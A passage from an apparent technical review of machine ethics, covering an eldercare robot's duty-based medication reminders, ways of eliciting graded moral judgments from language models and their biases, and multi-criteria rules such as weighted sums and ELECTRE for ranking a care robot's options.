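The Andersons applied the method to a prototype medication reminder on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. An overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause (none, some or considerable) and the number of hours until that harm would occur. The overseer enters similar information about the benefit. The program then adjusts the scores of the robot's actions as time passes.

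A story in the 2015 paper shows how this could work. A resident who is busy talking puts off taking a medicine meant to make him more comfortable, and the robot accepts the delay because little is at stake. Later, a doctor indicates that the resident will soon be in considerable pain without the medicine. When the resident ignores a second reminder, the robot tells a nurse, because waiting has become more harmful even though the duties are the same.

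Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, describe an eldercare robot with six actions and seven duties. In their worked example, every action scores 0 on three of the duties (minimising harm, avoiding long periods without interaction and preventing immobility). The table gives the scores on the other four duties.

| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy |
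|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot chooses "remind". Charging dominates engaging, warning and notifying, but none of the remaining actions (charging, reminding and seeking a task) dominates another, because each does best on a different duty. Adding the scores doesn't separate them either, because all three total −1. The robot therefore needs the learned principle to determine which duty matters most here.

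*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports versions of the system in a simulated and a real robot. These show that the method can control a robot's behaviour, but whether that behaviour is right still depends on the scores and the principle.

### Learning the weights of reasons

Another approach is to learn how much each reason weighs. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) represents a situation as a graph of reasons for and against each option. Other facts can strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason.

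In their example, you promised your mother you would eat a piece of cake, but your hungry niece is sitting next to you. The promise and your own pleasure are reasons for eating it, each with weight 2. Her hunger (3) and her pleasure (2) are reasons for giving it to her, and her earlier theft of a toy (3) is a reason against giving it to her. Eating the cake wins by 4 to 2. Then your mother releases you from the promise, which cancels that reason, and you learn that your niece regrets the theft, which lowers its weight from 3 to 1. Giving her the cake now wins by 4 to 2.

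Each option has a single total, so the ranking is always transitive. The verdict is less informative than the totals because only the options with the highest total are permissible and all others are forbidden, no matter how far they fall short.

Experts have to supply the graph and the verdicts on the training cases. A genetic algorithm then searches for weights that reproduce those verdicts. It starts with ten sets of weights and runs for 100 rounds. In each round, it tends to keep the sets that get the most cases right, mixes some of them and makes random changes.

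Alcaraz and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial cases generated from random graphs with known weights. With 200 training cases and 50 reasons and other relevant facts, it judged about 90% of new cases correctly. Accuracy stayed above 90% on average even when each training verdict had a 40% chance of being replaced by a random one. GenEth cannot learn from such inconsistent verdicts until someone removes the contradictions.

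However, a version that gave every reason the same weight, with no learning, still got 62% to 73% of cases right. Much of the accuracy therefore came from the graph, which experts would have to draw in a real application. The experiments show that the algorithm can recover verdicts produced by this kind of model, but because the cases were artificial, they don't show that people's moral judgments fit it.

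A third possibility is to learn priorities among reasons without giving them numbers. The philosopher John Horty has represented the weight of reasons by a partial order. He co-leads a project, supported by the Vienna research fund WWTF, to derive complex norms from simple decisions, much as lawyers reason from earlier cases. Suppose ward staff decide that the robot should report a missed heart medicine even though the patient objects. The robot could record that the medical risk outranks the objection in this situation, without scoring the risk as a 2 or a 3.

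Priorities avoid false precision, but Alcaraz and colleagues object that a partial order provides no natural way to combine reasons. If the medical risk outranks the patient's objection, the robot still can't determine whether it also outranks the objection and a privacy concern together. With numerical weights, the robot could add the two and compare the total with the risk, provided the numbers are meaningful enough to add.

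### Who sets the scores

In GenEth, the ethicist names the relevant features, says how strongly each is present and chooses the better action. The program infers from these judgements whether there is a duty to maximise or minimise each feature. On the robot, sensors and the overseer's estimates also affect the scores. Language models can now supply scores too, but their reliability is a separate question.

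Anderson and Anderson argue that this structure helps locate disagreements. Suppose two ethicists disagree about whether the care robot should call the nurse at once. They may disagree about a feature, if only one thinks privacy matters here. They may disagree about a degree, if one scores the call −2 on autonomy and the other −1 because the patient can still refuse when the nurse arrives. Or they may agree on every score but disagree about whether preventing harm outweighs respecting autonomy.

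The finished principle doesn't preserve this information. GenEth learns from verdicts that ethicists agree on, and the Andersons hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. They suggest that a later version could attach a probability to each clause, perhaps based on the size of the majority behind it. Without some measure of agreement, a nurse who sees that C and D are tied can't tell whether the ethicists all considered them equal or disagreed about the scores. A hospital could keep each ethicist's scores, learn a separate principle from each set and alert the nurse whenever the principles recommend different actions.

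## Obtaining graded judgments from language models

GenEth gets its scores from an ethicist, but a designer could instead use a language model, which will score any option in seconds. The designer could ask the model how acceptable it is for the care robot to call the nurse now, and put the answer into the robot's table. However, the answer depends partly on the response form, meaning the wording, order, labels and scale of the question. Researchers use four main methods to get a graded judgment, and each distorts the result differently.

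### A number on a stated scale

The simplest method is to describe the case, name an action, define the two ends of a scale and ask for a number. In one prompt from *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asks how morally acceptable an action is, from 0 (totally unacceptable) to 10 (totally acceptable), and tells the model to reply with a single integer.

Direct ratings work with almost any model, and nobody has to interpret the reply. But *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which studies ratings of text quality, reports that they are often unstable and bunch near the top of the scale. If C (remind, then report) and D (call now) both get 8, the designer can't tell whether the model treats them as equal or the scale is too coarse to separate them.

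Some models also decline to give a number. In Huang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite declined 118 times, mostly on two dilemmas about assisted suicide, although it did discuss them. An average that leaves out these replies covers only the questions the model rated.

### The probabilities of the answer tokens

A language model writes in small units called tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. If the prompt asks for a single digit, we can read the probabilities of all the digits instead of recording only the digit the model prints. We divide these probabilities by their total so that they sum to 1, multiply each digit by its probability, and add the results.

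Suppose a model rates D on a scale from 0 to 5, assigning a probability of 0.55 to a rating of 3 and 0.45 to a rating of 4. The expected rating is 3.45. For A (accept the refusal), it assigns 0.55 to 3 and 0.45 to 2, so the expected rating is 2.55. The most likely printed answer is 3 in both cases. *TrustJudge* (2025) recommends the expected rating because keeping only the most likely score discards the rest of the distribution.

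Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used a version of this method on 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour, rated from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Kirgis multiplied the three most likely answers by their probabilities and added the results without dividing by the total probability, which makes the score too low if other answers have some of the probability. With 0.5 on "3", 0.3 on "2" and 0.1 on "4", the formula gives 2.5, while dividing by the total of 0.9 gives about 2.8. The error is often negligible. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), which studies ratings of summaries, found that the five digits on its scale always had at least 99.97% of the probability.

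A bigger limitation is that probabilities aren't available for every model. Kirgis could get them only from xAI's models and OpenAI's non-reasoning models, and averaged ten separate answers for each of the others. Differences between companies in that study may therefore partly reflect the difference in method.

When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning may contain digits other than the score, as in "Step 2". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) deals with this by searching for the digit after the word "Score". Even then, the probabilities depend on the reasoning the model has just written, which might differ in another run.

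Very different distributions can also have the same expected rating. A model that gives 0 and 5 a probability of 0.5 each has an expected rating of 2.5, as does one that splits its probability equally between 2 and 3. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) calculates the variance as well as the mean, which distinguishes the two cases. Both numbers describe how likely the model is to print each digit, including any tendency to favour certain digits, rather than its credence that the act is right.

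### Repeated forced choices

Another method is to make the model choose between two actions many times and grade each action by how often the model chooses it. The designer then doesn't have to define a scale or rely on the model to use one consistently.

The share of runs in which a model chooses an action measures how reliably the model chooses it, which may differ from how much better the model rates it than the alternatives. A model that slightly but consistently favours action D will choose it in every run. The share is also imprecise when estimated from only a few runs. If a model chooses D in seven of ten runs, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9.

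Researchers disagree about how forcing models to choose among fixed options affects their answers. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes one study in which models' survey answers became close to random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another study it describes, models aligned more strongly with particular cultures when they could answer without fixed options.

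### Free text and a second model

In the last method, the model describes what it would do in its own words, and a second model sorts the reply into a category. The first model's prompt contains no scale or labels that could bias its answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, uses open answers alongside a five-point agreement scale, partly because open answers are closer to how people ordinarily use chatbots.

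The second model can make mistakes, so people need to check it. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 sorted open answers into five levels of agreement. Two people sorted 100 of the same answers, and GPT-4.1 differed from either of them by two or more levels on only four.

Free-text replies often give a decision without a degree. To get a graded judgment, the researcher has to sort replies into several levels, as that study did, or collect many replies and calculate the share that favours each action.

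### Measuring one stance in several ways

Huang compared graded questions, forced choices and free text on the same 20 established dilemmas, which concern sacrificing some people to save others, failing to act, redistributing money and assisted dying. In each, one action does harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, while the alternative follows the rule. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning they allowed, and ran 1.35 million trials. Some models refused to discuss two dilemmas involving a vet, so the main results cover the other 18.

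For the graded measure, Huang rated both actions in every dilemma and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. The stance is then:

θ = (mean rating of the action) − (mean rating of its alternative)

The stance is the difference between two options' average ratings, and it runs from −1 to 1. If a model's average ratings are 0.6 for D and 0.3 for A, its stance on calling the nurse instead of accepting the refusal is 0.3. The subtraction removes a general tendency to rate high or low, so ratings of 0.8 and 0.5 give the same stance. It also hides whether both options are poor, which a nurse might want to know, since ratings of 0.4 and 0.1 also give 0.3. With more than two options, the stance depends on which alternative is used for comparison. If C has a rating of 0.7, D's stance is 0.3 against A but −0.1 against C.

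Each rating came from 12 forms of a question, which combined two scales (0–10 and 0–100), three wordings ("acceptable", "right" and "should") and two directions, with the high end meaning acceptable in some forms and unacceptable in others. A model with a completely stable stance would give the same θ on all 12 forms, but the typical spread between forms was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. That spread is small compared with the variation between dilemmas, where θ spanned at least 1.35 of the 2 available units in every configuration.

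Across configurations, a median of about 90% of this variation came from the form of the question and 10% from differences between repeats of the same question. Wording and direction accounted for most of the variation between forms, while the choice between a 0–10 and a 0–100 scale accounted for 2% to 3%. About 40% of the repeated questions got identical answers every time. Asking one question 50 times can therefore produce a very precise average that would change if the question were reworded.

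### Splitting an answer into stance and bias

For the forced choices, Huang paired questions that should get opposite answers, such as "Do you approve of calling the nurse now?" and "Do you oppose calling the nurse now?" Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the call when "yes" means support, and p₋ the probability that it supports the call when "no" means support. Then:

- stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1
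- bias: b = p₊ − p₋

Suppose the model says "yes" to the first question 40% of the time and "no" to the second 90% of the time. Its stance is 0.4 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.3, and its bias is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, a strong tendency to answer "no". An evaluator would conclude that the model leans against calling the nurse if they asked only the first question, and that it strongly favours calling if they asked only the second.

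The largest bias was −0.91, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, so the model must on average have said "no" to both questions at least 91% of the time. Huang then reversed the order in which the prompt listed "yes" and "no". This split the bias into −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards whichever answer came last.

A model might answer "no" twice because it is neutral about an action, neither approving of it nor opposing it. Two honest answers would then give it a bias of −1. Huang accepts that yes-or-no data alone cannot rule this out. But a neutral model should also give two negative answers when the prompt replaces the words with letters, as in "A for yes or B for no". Sonnet 4.5's preference for the negative answer shrank to 0.13 with 1 and 2 and disappeared with A and B, although the A and B result covers only 11 dilemmas. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from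 the word "no".

The letters also revealed a bias that the ordinary questions had hidden. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a yes-no bias of only −0.08, so it would have passed a standard check. With letters, its bias towards the affirmative answer was 0.42, whichever letter stood for that answer. Huang's figures imply that it affirmed "approve" about 57% of the time and "oppose" about 85% of the time, whereas the two rates would add up to 100% if its answers were consistent. In an ordinary question, "yes" is both a word and an affirmative answer, so a bias against the word can cancel a bias towards affirming.

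The 0.42 depends on how Huang reversed the question. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", Luna's attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and Luna's bias towards the word "no" grew from 0.03 to 0.29. The size and even the kind of bias change with the wording, so no single number can describe how biased a model is.

Letting models reason before answering reduced the largest biases but didn't remove them all. Sonnet 4.5's bias fell by 0.70. Luna's yes-no bias barely changed, although its preference for the affirmative answer fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at high reasoning effort. At low effort, the models often didn't reason, and Claude Sonnet 5 skipped reasoning in 99% of calls. Studies should therefore report how much the models reasoned as well as the effort setting.

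### Why easy cases hide bias

Bias appears mainly where a model is close to undecided. Huang describes this with a curve:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, m is how far the form of the question shifts the model, and s is how gradually the model's choices change with its stance. If m and s are both 0.2, a stance of 0 gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 for the two questions, a bias of 0.46. A stance of 0.8 gives 0.99 and 0.95, a bias of 0.04. The form of the question shifts the model equally in both cases, but the stronger stance makes the same answer very likely for both questions.

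A model that is unreliable on hard cases could therefore show almost no bias on a test made up of clear-cut ones. Huang used the curve to predict Claude Haiku 4.5's average bias on ten new dilemmas. The predicted word bias was −0.44 and the measured value was −0.49. For position bias, the prediction was −0.37 and the measured value was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were weak (correlations of 0.20 and 0.39), and for position, reusing the old average would have worked better. The curve explains why bias varies between cases, but it isn't accurate enough to correct a particular answer.

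### Are graded questions better?

Graded questions avoided the worst failures in this experiment. The comparison between 0.91 and 0.21 is fair, because a bias of b means the two questions put the stance b above and b below its average. But 0.91 is the most extreme of 23 results, and several configurations had average yes-no biases below 0.10, smaller than the spread of any graded measure.

The 23,035 free-text answers that Huang collected from 21 configurations provide a further check. Judge models from two families sorted each answer by the action chosen. Both judges found a clear decision in 97.5% of the answers. They agreed on 99.3% of those they both scored and never assigned opposite decisions. Within each configuration, the free-text stances correlated with the graded ones across dilemmas (median r = 0.87).

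This is good evidence that the graded scale measures something stable about each model's answers. But the stances from balanced yes-no pairs matched the free text equally well (also 0.87), so it isn't evidence that the match comes from grading. Reversing the questions and averaging seems to matter more than replacing "yes" and "no" with numbers.

A correlation also doesn't show that the ratings form an interval scale, that 0.5 from one model means the same as 0.5 from another, or that either rating is morally right. The models may have seen these well-known dilemmas in training, so their stances on unfamiliar cases could be less stable.

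Comparing methods can still help explain a surprising score. In a dilemma set in Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash had a stance of +0.99, while the other models averaged −0.67. Gemini gave high numbers when high meant acceptable and low numbers when low meant acceptable, and its free-text answers chose the same action. The score therefore reflected an unusual stance rather than a backwards reading of the scale.

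Irrelevant details in the description of a case can still affect a model's judgment when the scale is reversed or the answer is free text. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added phrases such as "feeling joy" or "feeling sadness" to descriptions of everyday acts. On a scale from 1 to 7, positive emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's average rating by 1.21 and negative ones lowered it by 1.15. The shifts for GPT-5.1 were 0.12 and 0.24. Four human raters gave slightly higher ratings with either kind of emotion. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since remorse can bear on how we judge a person, but a designer who wants a score for the act should describe it without mentioning emotions.

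### "Equal" and "it depends"

Huang finds that models nearly always commit to an action, but one of the free-text prompts begins "You must decide", so it is still a forced choice, only without labels. Models often decline to take a side when the prompt allows it.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They first asked each model which of two values mattered more in the abstract, then gave it concrete dilemmas in which the values conflicted. The model had to choose a side in one version, while the other also let it answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

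When neutral answers were available, models chose them in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. In the concrete dilemmas, some Mistral models were neutral almost every time, and Gemma-3-4B answered "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly still picked a side. A forced-choice format would have recorded all of the neutral answers as preferences.

Mahajan and colleagues then ranked the 16 values by how often each one won, leaving out neutral answers, and compared the ranking from the abstract comparisons with the one from the dilemmas. Allowing neutral answers in the abstract comparisons brought the two rankings closer. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. Also allowing them in the dilemmas lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models.

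The improvement makes sense if weak preferences are mostly noise, since the neutral options remove them. Excluding so many neutral answers left few choices for building the second ranking, so the later collapse doesn't show that the models' values contradict each other. A model that answers "Depends" 95% of the time has given a fairly clear answer, but a ranking can't represent it.

The two neutral answers also mean different things. "Equal" reports a tie, whereas "depends" might mean that the model needs more facts or that the options are incomparable. Mahajan and colleagues add them together as "neutrality", which is enough to show that forced choices hide something. For the care robot, the designer should count them separately and ask what the answer depends on, because a missing fact about the medicine is something the robot can look up. (Whether a model abstains when it ought to is a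 separate problem.)

### How long should the scale be?

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twenty-five of the items came from MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one rater always scores a point higher than the other.

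| Scale | Agreement on moral items | Agreement on all items |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.891 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.843 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.857 | 0.840 |

The shortest scale did best, but the evidence for it is modest. With only 25 moral items, a different selection could plausibly change the scales' ranking. The human raters also switched scales, so the differences may partly reflect how people use numbers. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could answer 3.7 out of 5. The study therefore compares ranges of numbers, and it can't show whether six whole-number grades are better than eleven.

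The models' own ratings of moral items hardly depended on the scale. After rescaling, each model's three sets of ratings agreed at about 0.96 on average, compared with 0.74 when the models rated the quality of chatbot replies. This fits Huang's finding that scale length explains little of the variation in moral ratings. A 0–5 scale is a sensible default for matching human ratings, provided the people used the same scale. A designer will gain more by varying the wording and direction than by changing the scale's length.

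### Moral and other kinds of value

When a model scores several criteria, its judgment of one might affect its scores for the others. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested this in *Value Entanglement* with 17 actions ranging from very bad to very good. They wrote each action in four versions with different numbers of grammatical errors, and asked people and models to rate the sentences for morality and for grammar.

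People's ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about using retirement savings to fund clean water. The larger commercial models mostly rated grammar independently of morality. But when Cho and colleagues placed a watch or a clock in each scene and asked what it was worth, GPT-5.4 nano's price ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with morality.

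The models' moral ratings closely followed human ones (correlations of 0.91 to 0.99) and had almost no relationship with grammar or price, so the effect ran in only one direction. When the researchers reversed the internal activity associated with morality in three open models, the grammar and price ratings became more accurate, which suggests that moral information was interfering with them.

That is more reassuring for somebody who wants only a moral score than for somebody filling in the care robot's table. If the hospital added a criterion for staff time, a model might rate calling the nurse as quicker because it rates the call as morally better. The final ranking would then count the moral judgment twice. Cho and colleagues didn't test whether moral criteria such as benefit and autonomy affect each other. A designer can check this by changing one fact at a time. For example, making only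 the medicine more important should change the score for preventing harm but not the score for autonomy.

### A procedure for the care robot

These findings suggest the following way to compare two options, such as calling the nurse now (D) and accepting the refusal (A).

1. Describe both options in full and rate each in a separate conversation, so that the first answer can't influence the second.
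2. Use at least two scales and two wordings. Ask every question in both directions, once with the high end meaning acceptable and once with it meaning unacceptable.
3. Repeat each question about five times. If there is money for more calls, spend it on new wordings before extra repeats.
4. Divide each rating by the top of its scale, and subtract the result from 1 if the high end meant unacceptable.
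5. Subtract A's rating from D's within each form, then report the average difference and its spread. Report each option's own average too, along with the number of refusals and neutral answers.

The table shows invented results for one wording, with each rating already averaged over its repeats.

| Form | Rating of D | Rating of A | D rescaled | A rescaled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
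| 0–5, high is acceptable | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0–5, high is unacceptable | 2 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0–100, high is acceptable | 65 | 30 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0–100, high is unacceptable | 45 | 70 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The average difference is 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.09 across the four forms. The model rates D above A in all of them, so this preference doesn't depend on these changes of form. If the difference between C and D were positive in some forms and negative in others, the designer should record that the model gave no stable ranking of the two, even if it rated C slightly higher on average.

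For important decisions, free-text answers are worth adding to check that they favour the same option. The record should also include the model's version, its reasoning setting and the date. When Huang repeated identical prompts days or weeks later, Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time, but Luna only 85.6%. Luna's average stance hardly changed, so a hospital using such a model should rely on averages and never on a single reply.

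## Combining several criteria into a ranking

The care robot needs an aggregation rule to turn the three scores for each option into one ranking of the options, whether the scores come from an ethicist or a language model. Multi-criteria decision analysis, a branch of operations research, offers several families of such rules, which differ mainly in how far a good score on one criterion can make up for a bad score on another. Depending on the rule, A, B, C or D can rank first in the robot's table.

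### Weighted sums

The most familiar rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds the products:

V(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is the score of option x on criterion i, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. If every weight is 1, the ranking is the same as before: C (remind, then report), D (call now), B (remind, then accept), A (accept and record), E (accept without a record). If the hospital triples the weight of autonomy, A ranks first with a total of 3, B, C and E tie on 2, and D falls to −3.

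Using a weighted sum means accepting that a large enough gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another, at a fixed rate of exchange. D scores one point higher than C on harm prevention and two points lower on autonomy, so D ranks above C only if harm prevention has more than twice the weight of autonomy.

Bouyssou's *Outranking Methods* describes a more general version, in which the analyst converts each raw score into a value and then adds the weighted values. The step from −2 to −1 can then count for more than the step from +1 to +2. This approach ranks every pair of options, but it requires detailed information about trade-offs.

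Several small advantages can also together outweigh one large disadvantage. *Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) compares two options on four equally weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 10. The first option scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first has the higher average, 8.125 to 8.100, although it is 3.1 points worse on the last criterion. Raising the second option's third score from 7.3 to 7.5 reverses the ranking.

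### An option that no weights can choose

Averaging the scores of A and C proves that no set of non-negative weights makes B the sole winner, even though no option in the robot's table dominates B.

| | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of A and C | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The average matches B on benefit and autonomy and beats it by half a point on preventing harm. So for any weights,

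(V(A) + V(C)) / 2 − V(B) = 0.5 × (weight of preventing harm)

The right-hand side is never negative, so at least one of A and C always totals at least as much as B. B can share first place only if preventing harm has no weight. With weights of 0, 1 and 1, for example, A, B and C all total 1.

*ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard term "unsupported" for a nondominated outcome that no weighted sum can select. More generally, *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) states that weighted sums miss any outcome that a mixture of other outcomes dominates. According to *A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm* (2019), unsupported outcomes may be the majority of nondominated outcomes when the choices are whole numbers, as when a planner picks items from a list.

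*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states the theorem that a weighted sum never selects a dominated option if every weight is positive. This guarantee is lost if any weight is zero. For example, if only autonomy counts, the dominated option E ties with A for first place.

Failing to select B is not necessarily a mistake, but the proof gives no moral reason to reject B. A robot that tossed a coin between A and C would do at least as well as B on average. But on any particular night the patient would get either A or C, and ward staff might reasonably prefer B as the middle course.

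The result also depends on the sizes of the steps between scores. Suppose we change every −1 in the table to −0.2, which keeps the scores in the same order. With weights of 1, 0.1 and 1.5, B now totals 1.3, C 1.1 and A 0.98, so B ranks first.

### Putting the criteria in order

A lexicographic rule compares options the way a dictionary orders words. Option x beats option y if x scores higher on the most important criterion on which they differ. The designer ranks the criteria but doesn't need to assign them weights. Drechsler and Plump's program uses its priorities this way.

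If preventing harm comes first and benefit second, the ranking is D, C, B, A, E. If autonomy comes first, the ranking is A, E, B, C, D. A and E tie at +2 on autonomy, and A ranks higher because its benefit score is higher. E ranks above B, although B is better on both of the other criteria, because the rule uses those criteria only to break ties on autonomy.

This rule suits somebody who thinks that no amount of a lesser value can make up for any loss of a greater one. It uses only the order of scores within each criterion, so changing the scores without changing their order does not affect the result. But even a tiny difference on the first criterion decides which of two options ranks higher. With harm as the first criterion, D would still rank above C if calling at once prevented only slightly more harm than waiting half an hour.

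### Judging by the worst criterion

A third rule gives each option the value of its lowest score:

V(x) = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

C's lowest score is 0, B's is −1, and A, D and E each have a lowest score of −2, so C ranks first and B second. On this view, an option is only as acceptable as its worst feature, so D's excellent score for preventing harm can't make up for its disregard for the patient's wishes.

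The plain version ties A with E, although A dominates E. To fix this, we can compare the second-lowest scores when the lowest are equal, and the third-lowest when those are equal too. The second-lowest scores are +1 for D, −1 for A and −2 for E, so the full ranking becomes C, B, D, A, E.

The worst-criterion rule needs no trade-off rates, but it compares scores across criteria, so somebody has to judge that a 0 for autonomy is better than a −1 for preventing harm. If the ward scored C's half-hour of pressure on the patient at −1.5 for autonomy instead of 0, B would win.

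This rule can also use weights, and can then select options that a weighted sum misses. The weighted version subtracts each option's score from the best score on that criterion (+2, +1 and +2), multiplies these shortfalls by the weights, and chooses the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If autonomy has weight 2 and the other criteria have weight 1, the largest weighted shortfalls are 4 for A, 3 for B, 4 for C, 8 for D and 4 for E, so the rule selects B alone.

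### Outranking and vetoes

Bernard Roy and others began developing outranking methods in France in the late 1960s, because they had found it hard to reduce practical problems to a single value function. Roy's family of methods has the name ELECTRE. They compare options in pairs and ask whether there is enough support for the claim that x is at least as good as y, and no serious objection to it. Bouyssou sets out the two tests in ELECTRE I, the oldest version:

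1. Add the weights of the criteria on which x scores at least as high as y, and divide by the total weight. The result must reach a chosen threshold.
2. Check the remaining criteria. If y beats x by too much on any of them, that criterion vetoes the claim.

Option x outranks option y if x passes both tests. Two options are indifferent if each outranks the other, and incomparable if neither does.

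For the care robot, suppose the three criteria have equal weight, two of the three must support the claim, and a gap of 3 or more triggers a veto. We leave out E, which A dominates. (E equals A on two criteria, so this version would call them indifferent.)

| Claim | Criteria in support | Largest gap against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C at least as good as A | Harm, benefit | 2 | Outranks |
| C at least as good as B | Harm, benefit | 1 | Outranks |
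| B at least as good as A | Harm, benefit | 1 | Outranks |
| C at least as good as D | Benefit, autonomy | 1 | Outranks |
| D at least as good as C | Harm, benefit | 2 | Outranks |
| D at least as good as B | Harm, benefit | 3 | Veto on autonomy |
| D at least as good as A | Harm, benefit | 4 | Veto on autonomy |

The other five claims fail because only autonomy supports them. So C outranks A and B, B outranks A, C and D are indifferent, and D is incomparable with both A and B.

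D therefore outranks C and C outranks B, but D does not outrank B, so no ordinary ranking can represent these comparisons. The result still makes some sense, because the losses of autonomy from B to C and from C to D are each tolerable, while the loss from B to D is not. Figueira and colleagues regard such results as a weakness only for people who insist in advance that preferences must be transitive.

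ELECTRE I uses the comparisons to choose a shortlist. No option on the shortlist may outrank another on it, and every option left off must be outranked by one that is on it. Here, the shortlist could be either C alone or B and D together. To avoid this ambiguity, the method first merges options that outrank each other in a cycle, so C and D count as one item, which becomes the shortlist. The drawback is that a nurse who sees "C or D" will not learn that D is incomparable with B.

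The shortlist also depends on which options are available. The robot shortlists D but not B when C is an option, and shortlists both when C is removed. Figueira and colleagues accept that most ELECTRE methods violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and they interpret a reversal between two options as a sign that the comparison was never robust. They also note that these methods can't give each option a convincing score and work best with more than five criteria, whereas the robot has three.

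Later versions of ELECTRE ignore small differences between scores. In the example where the weighted sums differed by 0.025 points, Figueira and colleagues treat gaps of up to 1 point as ties and gaps of more than 2 as clear preferences. For gaps in between, a criterion gives part of its weight to the option that is behind. The first option then has support of 0.75, and the second has 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.9 (the paper prints 0.8). A veto threshold of 3 points also prevents the first option from outranking the second, because it is 3.1 points behind on the last criterion. Changing the score of 7.3 to 7.5 no longer affects the result.

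### Sorting into classes

Sometimes the nurse only needs to know which options are good enough, not which is best. ELECTRE TRI sorts options into ordered classes by comparing each option with fixed profiles, imaginary options that mark the boundaries between classes. In the cautious version, an option goes into the highest class whose lower boundary it outranks.

Suppose the ward uses three classes: "advised", "needs changes" and "not advised". An option must outrank the profile (+1, +1, +1) to enter the top class and (−1, −1, −1) to enter the middle one. The weights, majority and veto stay the same.

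| Option | Outranks the upper profile? | Outranks the lower profile? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No, only autonomy supports it | Yes | Needs changes |
| B | No, only autonomy supports it | Yes | Needs changes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Advised |
| D | No, veto on autonomy | Yes | Needs changes |
| E | No, only autonomy supports it | No, only autonomy supports it | Not advised |

An option's class depends only on its own scores and the profiles, so adding or removing other options can't change it. This makes sorting well suited to a system that has to judge single actions. The result is sensitive to the profiles, though. If the ward lowered the upper profile to (0, 0, 0), B, C and D would all be "advised". D's autonomy score would then be only two points below the profile, which is too small a gap for a veto.

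Ward staff may find it easier to classify familiar cases than to choose weights. Figueira and colleagues describe software that finds weights to fit those classifications.

### Layers of values

Machine ethics researchers have built several systems that combine these rules. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) groups values into layers. Each action promotes a value (+1), demotes it (−1) or does not affect it (0). The main version adds these numbers within each layer and compares actions lexicographically by layer, so a lower layer matters only if the actions tie on every layer above. Another version uses weights within the layers.

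In Badea's example, a diabetic named Hal has lost his insulin and will die unless he takes some from Carla's house. Carla is also diabetic.

| Action | Hal's life | Carla's life | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the insulin | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Don't take it | −1 | +1 | +1 |

If only Hal's life is in the top layer, he takes the insulin. If both lives are in the top layer, each action totals 0 there and the choice depends on property, so Hal must leave the insulin and die.

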